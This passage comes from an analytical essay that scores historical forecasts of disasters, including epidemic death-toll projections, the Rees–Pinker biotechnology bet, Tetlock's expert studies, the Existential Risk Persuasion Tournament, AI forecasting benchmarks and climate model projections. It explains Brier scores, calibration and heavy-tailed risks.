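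A forecast from late 2005 is easier to score. The H5N1 strain of bird flu was spreading in Asia, and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked two small groups of experts how likely the virus was to start passing efficiently between people within three years. The median answer was 15% among medical experts and 60% among experts from other fields. It did not happen, which favors the medical experts by about two to one, because their median implied an 85% chance of that outcome and the other group's implied 40%. A different and much milder strain, first noticed in Mexico, caused the next influenza pandemic in 2009.

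### Forecasts of how large an outbreak would be

Many of the most-quoted outbreak forecasts were worst cases or assumed that nobody would intervene.

| Outbreak | Forecast | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, US, 1976 | 1 million American deaths | None stated | One death |
| Variant CJD, UK, 2000 | 63 to 136,000 deaths | Upper figure a worst case | 178 deaths so far |
| H5N1 influenza, 2005 | 5 to 150 million deaths worldwide | If a pandemic started; no date | No pandemic; roughly 1,000 known cases, about half of them fatal |
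| 2009 influenza, US | 30,000 to 90,000 deaths | Planning scenario | About 12,500 deaths |
| 2009 influenza, UK | Up to 65,000 deaths | "Reasonable worst case" | 457 deaths |
| Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014 | 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones | No further intervention or change in behavior | About 19,000 reported cases |

The 1976 forecast was a false alarm. After a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that resembled the 1918 strain, the US health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that it "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Many scientists privately thought a pandemic was unlikely, with estimates of its probability as low as 2%. The virus never spread beyond the base, and it had disappeared months before vaccinations began in October, so vaccination doesn't explain why there was no pandemic. The government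 vaccinated more than 40 million people and then stopped because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare form of paralysis in several hundred of them.

The H5N1 range came from David Nabarro, whom the United Nations had just put in charge of its response to bird flu. He was estimating deaths if a pandemic started, so his forecast is still untested. WHO immediately gave a much lower range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The upper figures differed twentyfold because they assumed the next pandemic would resemble different past ones.

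Deaths in the 2009 pandemic fell below even the lower end of the American scenario, which President Obama's science advisers had called a planning scenario, not a prediction. British officials cut their worst case from 65,000 deaths in July to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as data came in. A worst case should turn out too high nearly every time, so one low death toll is little evidence against it. We would need dozens of worst cases, each with a stated probability, to tell whether officials set them at a sensible level.

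### The Ebola projection

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built its Ebola model to estimate future cases and help plan further control measures. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) found that cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone together were doubling about every 20 days. They multiplied the reported figures by 2.5 to allow for unrecorded cases, which raised their projection from 550,000 cases to 1.4 million.

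The model was accurate over short periods. Two weeks after the last data it used, its projections were 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. It projected about 8,000 cases by the end of September, when the two countries had reported about 6,000. Its projection for 20 January was almost thirty times too high.

Over long periods, small errors in a growth rate produce large errors in the projected number of cases. In the 112 days from 30 September to 20 January, 8,000 cases would grow to about 390,000 if they doubled every 20 days, but to about 106,000 if they doubled every 30 days. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but theirs ran for nearly five.

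They also wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out their newly announced measures. CDC director Thomas Frieden was optimistic on the day the report came out that the worst case would not happen, according to International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014). In the model's best-case scenario, 70% of patients would be in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December, and the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. The actual outcome was closer to this scenario. In the third week of January, Liberia reported eight new confirmed cases and Sierra Leone reported 117.

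The condition attached to the projection of 1.4 million cases was not met, so the projection should not be counted as a false alarm. But the condition was so broad that the projection was almost impossible to test. When thousands of people are dying of a disease that spreads through contact with bodies, families are likely to change how they bury the dead even without foreign help. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October, before most of the planned treatment units had opened, and nine of the eleven units that American troops built there never treated an Ebola patient. The projection may well have sped up the response, but we can't credit the response with the whole difference between 1.4 million cases and the actual number.

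Other Ebola forecasts were also too high. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* projected that the epidemic would still be getting worse at the end of 2014. A review cited by Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) found that only 37% of published Ebola predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven predictions that researchers had presented as best cases were too high.

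### Variant CJD

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. It is a better test of forecasting than Ebola because most victims had already eaten the infected meat when researchers made their forecasts. There was no cure, so heeding the warnings can't explain the low death toll.

HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000) reports that a team led by Neil Ferguson tried more than five million combinations of parameters in a model of deaths from the disease. The death tolls that fitted the data ranged from 63 to 136,000. The range was so wide because nobody knew how long the disease took to develop. If it took decades, the few dozen deaths by then could have been the start of a huge epidemic.

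The range contained the actual figure, near the bottom, but its upper limit was more than 2,000 times its lower limit. Reports of the range often left out the lower limit. Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* reports that Ferguson's side estimated a toll "closer to 136,000", which was actually their upper limit. The article was about a rival team in London, who expected about 100 deaths a year and at most a few thousand in all. They argued that if millions of people were infected, the incubation period would have to exceed a human lifetime, so most would die of something else first. Critics called the team's forecast too optimistic, but it proved too high, as the worst year, 2000, had 28 deaths.

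Forecasts of vCJD deaths improved quickly with more data. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues reported in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* that by early 2003 the upper limit on future deaths had fallen from about 50,000 to 7,000 and then to 540 within two years. Their best estimate was 40 more deaths by 2080, but the official count in NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025) implies 57 since early 2003. For 2003 to 2008, they had forecast 40 deaths, and there were 44.

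A later forecast was less accurate. Ghani's 2003 estimate covered only the 40% of people with the genotype found in every patient tested up to then. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, added people with other genotypes, who might take longer to fall ill, and infections through blood transfusion. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gave a median of 390 future cases and a range of 84 to 3,000. Seven people have died of the disease since the end of 2010, the last in 2016.

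Roberts and colleagues now expect 2.7 more cases on average, with a 48% chance of none. Their average depends heavily on how likely they consider very long incubation periods. It rose to 6.6 when they used a distribution with a heavier tail, and would be 17.9 if doctors had also missed four earlier cases. Hardly any data can settle which distribution is right, because the question concerns people who have not fallen ill.

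### How experts and the public forecast COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to make four forecasts about COVID-19 for the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Each person gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

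| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

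If people had been well calibrated, about 75% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts were therefore overconfident, and the public much more so. Members of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test were closer to the rest of the public than to the experts.

The public expected the disease to be several times deadlier than it was, but expected so few infections that they still underestimated deaths. The experts also overestimated the worldwide death rate. Only the death figure is a direct count. The researchers calculated infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, so the four questions are not independent tests. The researchers also asked for the best guess before the range, which tends to make ranges narrower.

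Other surveys from the same weeks had similar results. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that in March 2020, British health workers and members of the public underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration. In a German survey that month, the median forecast of deaths by the end of the year proved too low after 16 days.

American specialists also guessed too low, but they allowed for much more uncertainty. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) surveyed about 19 infectious disease modelers each week from February to May 2020 and averaged their probabilities. Five surveys asked about US deaths by the end of the year. The medians of the averaged forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The actual number was 336,802, which was within all five forecasts' uncertainty intervals. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans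 had died, the averaged forecast gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

The pooled median forecast of weekly case numbers was about 51% too low in the first four surveys and close to the actual count after that. McAndrew and Reich report that all thirteen of their 90% intervals contained the actual count. Recchia and colleagues point out that two 80% intervals published at the time did not. One of these, for 29 March, had an upper limit of 81,500 cases, but the actual count was 139,061. Both claims can be true, because a 90% interval is wider and includes more of the few very high guesses in the pool. Most individual experts were overconfident. The 29 March count was above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered possible.

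Statistical models had mixed results against human judgment. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two comparisons of COVID-19 forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and one in Britain. In both, people predicted cases better than the models did but predicted deaths worse than the models' combined forecast.

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson's team, by then at Imperial College London, published the most famous COVID-19 projection. It estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behavior. Both countries closed schools and businesses within weeks, so those figures can't be checked against the actual death tolls.

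### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees offered to bet that an accident or attack involving biotechnology would cause a disaster by 2020. In the version in his book *Our Final Hour*, quoted in Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, such an event "will have killed a million people". The version on the website Long Bets had a much easier threshold to reach, because it required a million casualties, including people who needed hospital treatment, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020.

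The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article they wrote together, gives both sides' reasons. Rees thought that biotechnology was giving dangerous abilities to more and more people, that no government could enforce rules worldwide, and that one rare event could outweigh years of steady progress. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill to engineer a pathogen. He also argued that when an extreme kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it.

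Past attacks support Pinker. The Rajneeshee cult poisoned 751 people in Oregon in 1984 but killed none, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Respondents to Lugar's survey had put the chance of a major biological terrorist attack by 2015 at 20%, and none occurred. The record of accidents is less reassuring. The 1977 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 700,000 people. Its virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which is why many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, something close to what Rees described had already happened 25 years before he proposed the bet.

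COVID-19 passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley notes that it caused about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so he would win only if the virus had come from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed that the virus's origin was too uncertain and postponed the decision.

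In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had called a laboratory origin more likely than not by the end of 2024. Pinker explained in *Betting men* (2024) that they had taken the criterion and deadline from a forecasting website because their own bet was "too-vague-to-settle". The matching Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as no, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

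By then both men thought a laboratory origin was more likely. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. The criterion depended on what eleven health agencies were willing to announce, and most of them had taken no position. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had both leaned towards a laboratory origin before the deadline, but neither was on the list.

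The evidence has not become much clearer since. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that most scientific data pointed to an animal origin. But ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025) reports that the group could not get the data it needed to assess a laboratory accident. Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) notes that nobody has identified the first person infected.

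We can still work out how the score depends on the answer. Suppose Rees's forecast amounted to 60% and Pinker's to 10%. (Long Bets takes only even bets, so neither man had to state a number.) If the virus came from animals, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.01, and Pinker does better. If it came from a laboratory, they are 0.16 and 0.81, and Rees does better. With a probability L of a laboratory origin, the expected scores are equal when

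0.16L + 0.36(1 − L) = 0.81L + 0.01(1 − L)

The two forecasts do equally well if the probability of a laboratory origin, L, is 35%, halfway between them. A lower probability favors Pinker's forecast and a higher one favors Rees's, so Pinker's own estimate of 60% would favor Rees's.

A laboratory origin would not confirm all of Rees's reasoning. He worried about "individual weirdos" as well as terrorists, but the suspected source in Wuhan is a large state institute.

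### Why an average error misleads

A few outbreaks cause nearly all the deaths. The 1918 influenza is often said to have killed 50 million people. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics killed about a million each, the 1977 pandemic perhaps 700,000, and the 2009 pandemic about 300,000. The mean of these five figures is 10.6 million, and the median is 1 million. Without 1918, the mean would be under 800,000.

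Statisticians often describe such data with a power law, in which the chance that an outbreak kills more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = (m / x)^α

for any x above some minimum m. If α is 1, an outbreak ten times larger is only ten times rarer. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, which in practice means that the average of past outbreaks keeps jumping whenever a new record is set. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found a tail this heavy in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), a study of 72 historical epidemics. The size of the human population puts a limit on the real average, but a century of data is far too short to estimate it well.

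When a few outbreaks cause most of the deaths, it is easy to misjudge a forecaster. In a hypothetical example, someone predicts 30,000 deaths for each of ten outbreaks. Nine of them kill 300 people each, and one kills 3 million. Nine of the ten forecasts were a hundred times too high, so the forecaster looks like an alarmist. But the forecasts add up to 300,000 deaths, about a tenth of the actual total, and hospitals that stocked supplies based on them would have had far too little.

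Actual death tolls are similarly lopsided. COVID-19 killed about 20,000 people on an average day in 2020 and 2021, more than the 1976 swine flu, variant CJD, H5N1 and the West African Ebola epidemic have killed combined. Counting how often forecasts were too high gives each of those outbreaks the same weight as COVID-19.

The probability a forecaster gave to very large outcomes is more informative. The American specialists' median forecasts for 2020 were too low, but their full distribution in mid-March gave nearly even odds of more than 250,000 deaths. Three weeks later, most of the British experts' ranges did not include the actual number of deaths.

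## Which kinds of forecaster have been more accurate?

No kind of forecaster has been the most accurate in every domain. Public figures who warned of disaster have the worst record, because many of them were nearly certain of events that did not happen. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on questions up to three years ahead, but superforecasters have almost no record on longer-range questions. Institutions that forecast with models did well on world population and global temperature, but less well on epidemics. Simple rules such as "nothing will change" are hard to beat over a few years, but anyone who relies on them will never predict a catastrophe.

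### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how well experts forecast. Over almost twenty years, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to forecast events inside and outside their own fields. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. They made 82,361 predictions in total, according to the Iowa City Public Library's review of *Superforecasting*.

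The experts in the book scored better overall than the "chimp", an imaginary forecaster who gave every possible future the same probability. They were worse calibrated than the chimp, but they discriminated better by enough to outweigh that. Good calibration is easy for a forecaster who never rates one event likelier than another, like Ana in the earlier example, who gave every disaster 10%. People often misreport these results. The *Journal of Accountancy*, for example, reported that the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than the dart throws of monkeys. Tetlock and colleagues have since pointed out that the book did not show this.

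The experts were poorly calibrated because they were overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock called this the book's major finding. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who read short briefings before forecasting and did clearly worse than the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, sums this up by saying that experts are bad at forecasting but others are worse. The book is also often summarized as showing that experts did no better than laypeople, but its "non-experts" were mostly the same professionals forecasting outside their own fields.

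Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists the book's scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* The table converts them into percentages.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasters predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
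| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

These figures also weaken the claim that nobody can forecast beyond five years. Tetlock later wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but the decline was small. The book included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones. When the 25-year forecasts came due, the nuclear proliferation experts were still considerably more accurate than the "no change" rule.

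The experts struggled to forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators more accurately than someone who simply assumed that each outcome would be as common as in the past.

How the experts reasoned mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials. Tetlock called those who explained most events with one big theory "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields. Experts whom journalists often consulted were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Ehrlich fits both descriptions, since he applied one theory of population growth to every poor country and was famous. But Tetlock's result is an average, so it can't show that any particular famous person is wrong.

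### How few old forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that would show how far ahead people can predict. His main conclusion was that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures only for other years. Another 1980 forecast, that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, is easy to score and was about 4% too high.

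Even clear forecasts are weak evidence about skill if nobody stated probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Judging skill also requires knowing how hard the questions were, and few studies recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, but its scoring method could count a forecast as wrong when most people would call it close. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser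 advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had more success with *The Year 2000* (1967), in which he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge the list. They rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business computing were among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

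Kahn and Wiener thought they would accept 90% to 95% of the forecasts on the list. If that means they gave each innovation a 92% chance, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every innovation a 50% chance. They described a second list as less likely, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have put the innovations on the first list above that. Even at 83%, they would have scored 0.39.

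### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows the most direct comparison between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and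 the 3rd.

Individual participants were no more accurate than rules that predict either no change or a continuation of current trends. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. But the "no change" rule gives every catastrophe a probability of zero, so it has the same weakness as Cleo's forecasts in the earlier example.

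The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual ones. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel. For averages, this follows from the arithmetic of the Brier score:

score of the average forecast = average individual score − variance of the forecasts

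If three people give an event 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens, their Brier scores average 0.447. Their average forecast is 40%, which scores 0.36. The difference, 0.087, is the variance of the three forecasts. The XPT used medians, for which this equality isn't exact, but the reasoning is similar. No method of combining forecasts can remove an error that all the forecasters share.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

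| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models was behind all four outcomes, so they were not independent. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by roughly 3 to 1, which is probably closer to the truth than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that results from treating them as independent.

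The experts' advantage on AI may not come only from knowing more about it. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters, but it made the climate experts less accurate, because climate technology progressed more slowly than even the superforecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters forecast 320,000 tons and the experts forecast 600,000.

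A later survey suggests that people who worry about AI don't always exaggerate its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They overestimated scores on one programming test (88%, against 80.9%) and underestimated them on one cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). Their largest error was forecasting combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

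### Does short-run accuracy favor either side on long-run risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the XPT's more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later.

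The XPT result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, and imprecise measurement hides correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score × reliability of the risk estimate)

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that isn't noise. Suppose it is 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates, and the true correlation is 0.3. The expected observed correlation is then about 0.15. With 169 people, that is at the threshold of statistical significance, so a study like this would find no significant correlation about half the time. These reliability figures are invented, but they aren't extreme.

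The resolved questions may also be a poor test of skill at forecasting an AI catastrophe, because people could do well on most of them by expecting trends to continue, and a catastrophe would be a sharp break with the past. The AI questions were about how fast the technology would improve, not how dangerous it would be, so the experts' better record on them supports only part of their case. Even when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the experts put the probability of extinction six times as high as the superforecasters did.

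The result does weaken one argument for the lower estimates, which is that superforecasters have proved more accurate. They earned that reputation in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in US government tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Participants forecast the answers to about 500 questions, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, superforecasters were still substantially better than chance, while ordinary participants were not. That record is impressive, but it is little evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2100 will be.

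More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the outcome will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, including the AIRO estimates of AI risk. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. ForecastBench tests forecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts, sports and other events.

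Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although working in teams is known to make them more accurate. The institute accepts that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for late 2026.

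Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the odds on betting markets. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to. Copying may be a sensible way to forecast next month's interest rates, but it would help much less with a global catastrophe by 2050, because people have little reason to bet on an event that might prevent them from being paid.

### Why climate projections did better

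Climate scientists have shown that long-range forecasts can be accurate. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the measurements, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, the projections averaged about 0.7.

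A climate projection can be wrong because the model gets the effect of greenhouse gases on temperature wrong, or because the modeler misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projected temperature change by the change in "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

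In James Hansen's 1988 climate projection, the model of the physics was much better than the assumptions about what people would do. His middle scenario overestimated warming by about 50%, mainly because he expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer than there turned out to be. Governments had agreed to restrict those industrial gases in 1987.

The physics was a good basis for a forecast because scientists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat long before they built these models. Temperature also responds gradually, and scientists could check each part of a model against observations. World3's designers had no comparable measurements of how resource depletion would make an economy shrink. But the climate projections have succeeded only at forecasting average temperature. How many people warming will kill also depends on how societies respond.

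### The record by domain

The table counts the forecasts we can check in each domain. It leaves out worst cases, scenarios without probabilities and forecasts whose conditions were not met. The two exceptions are World3's standard run, included as a test of a model, and the doomsday equation, included as a test of a trend rule. An empty cell means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Domain | Prominent individuals | Surveyed experts | Superforecasters | Institutions with models | Simple rules |
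|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine and population | 3: all too pessimistic | | | 4: three within 7%, one far too low | 1 (doomsday equation): far too high in the end |
| Metals and oil | 6: four too pessimistic, two roughly right | | | 1 (standard run): decline came too early | 5 metals, "no change" in real price since 1900: roughly right |
| Nuclear weapons | 4: all too high | 126 on which countries get the bomb: slightly high; 3 on the total: far too high | | | 126, "no change": too low |
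| National borders | | 120: slightly low | | | 120, "no change": too low |
| Epidemics | 1: far too high | 5 on COVID-19: four too low | | 5: three within 10%, one too high, one too low | |
| Global temperature | | | | 17: ten consistent, four too warm, three too cool | 17, "no change": too low |
| AI progress | | 4: all too low | 4: all too low, by more | | |
| Other technology | 100: over half too optimistic | 2: both too optimistic | 2: both too optimistic, by less | | |

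The numbers are not comparable across cells. The 126 proliferation questions cover overlapping periods and only three countries that acquired the bomb, while Ehrlich's and the Paddocks' forecasts count as two even though they reasoned the same way. The superforecasters' column is mostly empty because Tetlock's team began to identify them only in 2011.

Prominent individuals usually predicted more dramatic change, good or bad, than occurred. Kahn and Wiener overestimated technological progress about as confidently as Ehrlich overestimated famine. The row on metals and oil includes only people who predicted scarcity, so it leaves out Simon and Tierney, who were also public advocates and won their bets by predicting that scarcity would not come.

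Surveyed experts have no such consistent bias. They expected too many new nuclear states, too few COVID-19 deaths and too little progress in AI. The famous individuals' forecasts offer plenty of support for the claim that experts always exaggerate danger, but the surveys offer much less. No single correction, such as dividing every expert's estimate by ten, would have improved the forecasts in all three domains.

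## How far does the known record misrepresent past forecasting?

Lists of failed prophecies make past forecasters look worse than they were, because the lists leave out the disasters that someone forecast correctly and the ones that nobody forecast. Forecasters can also look better than they were, because vague warnings can't be proved wrong and people soon forget minor false alarms. Some disasters, such as the loss of most of the ozone layer, never came because people prevented them, but prevention explains few of the false alarms described so far. Only survivors can keep records, but this distorts the record, if at all, only for events that could kill everyone.

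### The four possible outcomes

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forecast it | Flooding of New Orleans, 2005; a new pandemic, 2020 | Famines that kill hundreds of millions, 1970s; a million American swine flu deaths, 1976 |
| Nobody forecast it | HIV/AIDS; the Chinese famine of 1959–61 | Most countries that experts never expected to build nuclear weapons |

A list of failed prophecies comes entirely from the top right cell, which holds warnings of disasters that didn't happen. We can't work out from that cell alone how often warnings prove right, or how many disasters happen without a warning.

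The bottom right cell has no natural limit, so researchers can count its contents only if they choose the questions in advance. Tetlock did this by asking proliferation experts about a fixed list of possible nuclear powers. Someone collecting failed prophecies would have kept only the 15 times these experts wrongly gave a country more than a 50% chance. With Tetlock's list, we can also count 51 times they did so correctly, about 24 cases they missed and several hundred low probabilities that proved right.

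### A flood that experts forecast

*In Harm's Way* (McQuaid and Schleifstein 2002), a series in the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*, described how a hurricane could push water over the levees and fill the city, much of which lies below sea level. The US Army Corps of Engineers had rated the eastern levees for a once-in-200-years flood, using calculations from the early 1960s. Lee Butler, an engineer the newspaper hired, made a rough estimate of once in 100 years.

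In July 2004 about 300 officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, striking New Orleans. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) traces the exercise, which Louisiana requested in 2000, to a near miss in 1998. After a budget cut, the state left out evacuation before the storm and the possibility that levees might break. Planning workshops resumed only in late July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans. Three days after Katrina struck, President Bush said, "I don't think anyone anticipated the breach of the levees," but the White House had received a report warning of levee breaches hours before the storm hit.

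The forecast of the Katrina flood was correct, but the forecasts of deaths were far too high. The Red Cross had expected 25,000 to 100,000 deaths, and the exercise projected about 60,000. The National Hurricane Center now puts the total at 1,392 across all the affected states, so even the lowest forecast was about 18 times the actual toll. The exercise had assumed that more than a million people would evacuate, so evacuation can't explain the whole gap. Katrina counts as a success or a false alarm depending on whether we score the forecast of the flood or of the death toll.

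Butler also gave a bad reason for worrying. He said that after 50 or 60 quiet years the city was "statistically" due for a flood. If the risk is 1% a year, it is still 1% after a quiet half-century.

### Disasters that nobody forecast

In 1972 the virologist Macfarlane Burnet and David White wrote that the most likely forecast for infectious disease was "that it will be very dull" (quoted in *Emerging infectious diseases*). They assumed that "no major catastrophes occur", which removes much of the forecast's content. HIV was already spreading in central Africa when they wrote. Doctors first described AIDS in June 1981 (De Cock, Jaffe and Curran, 2021, *Reflections on 40 Years of AIDS*), and it has since killed more than 40 million people.

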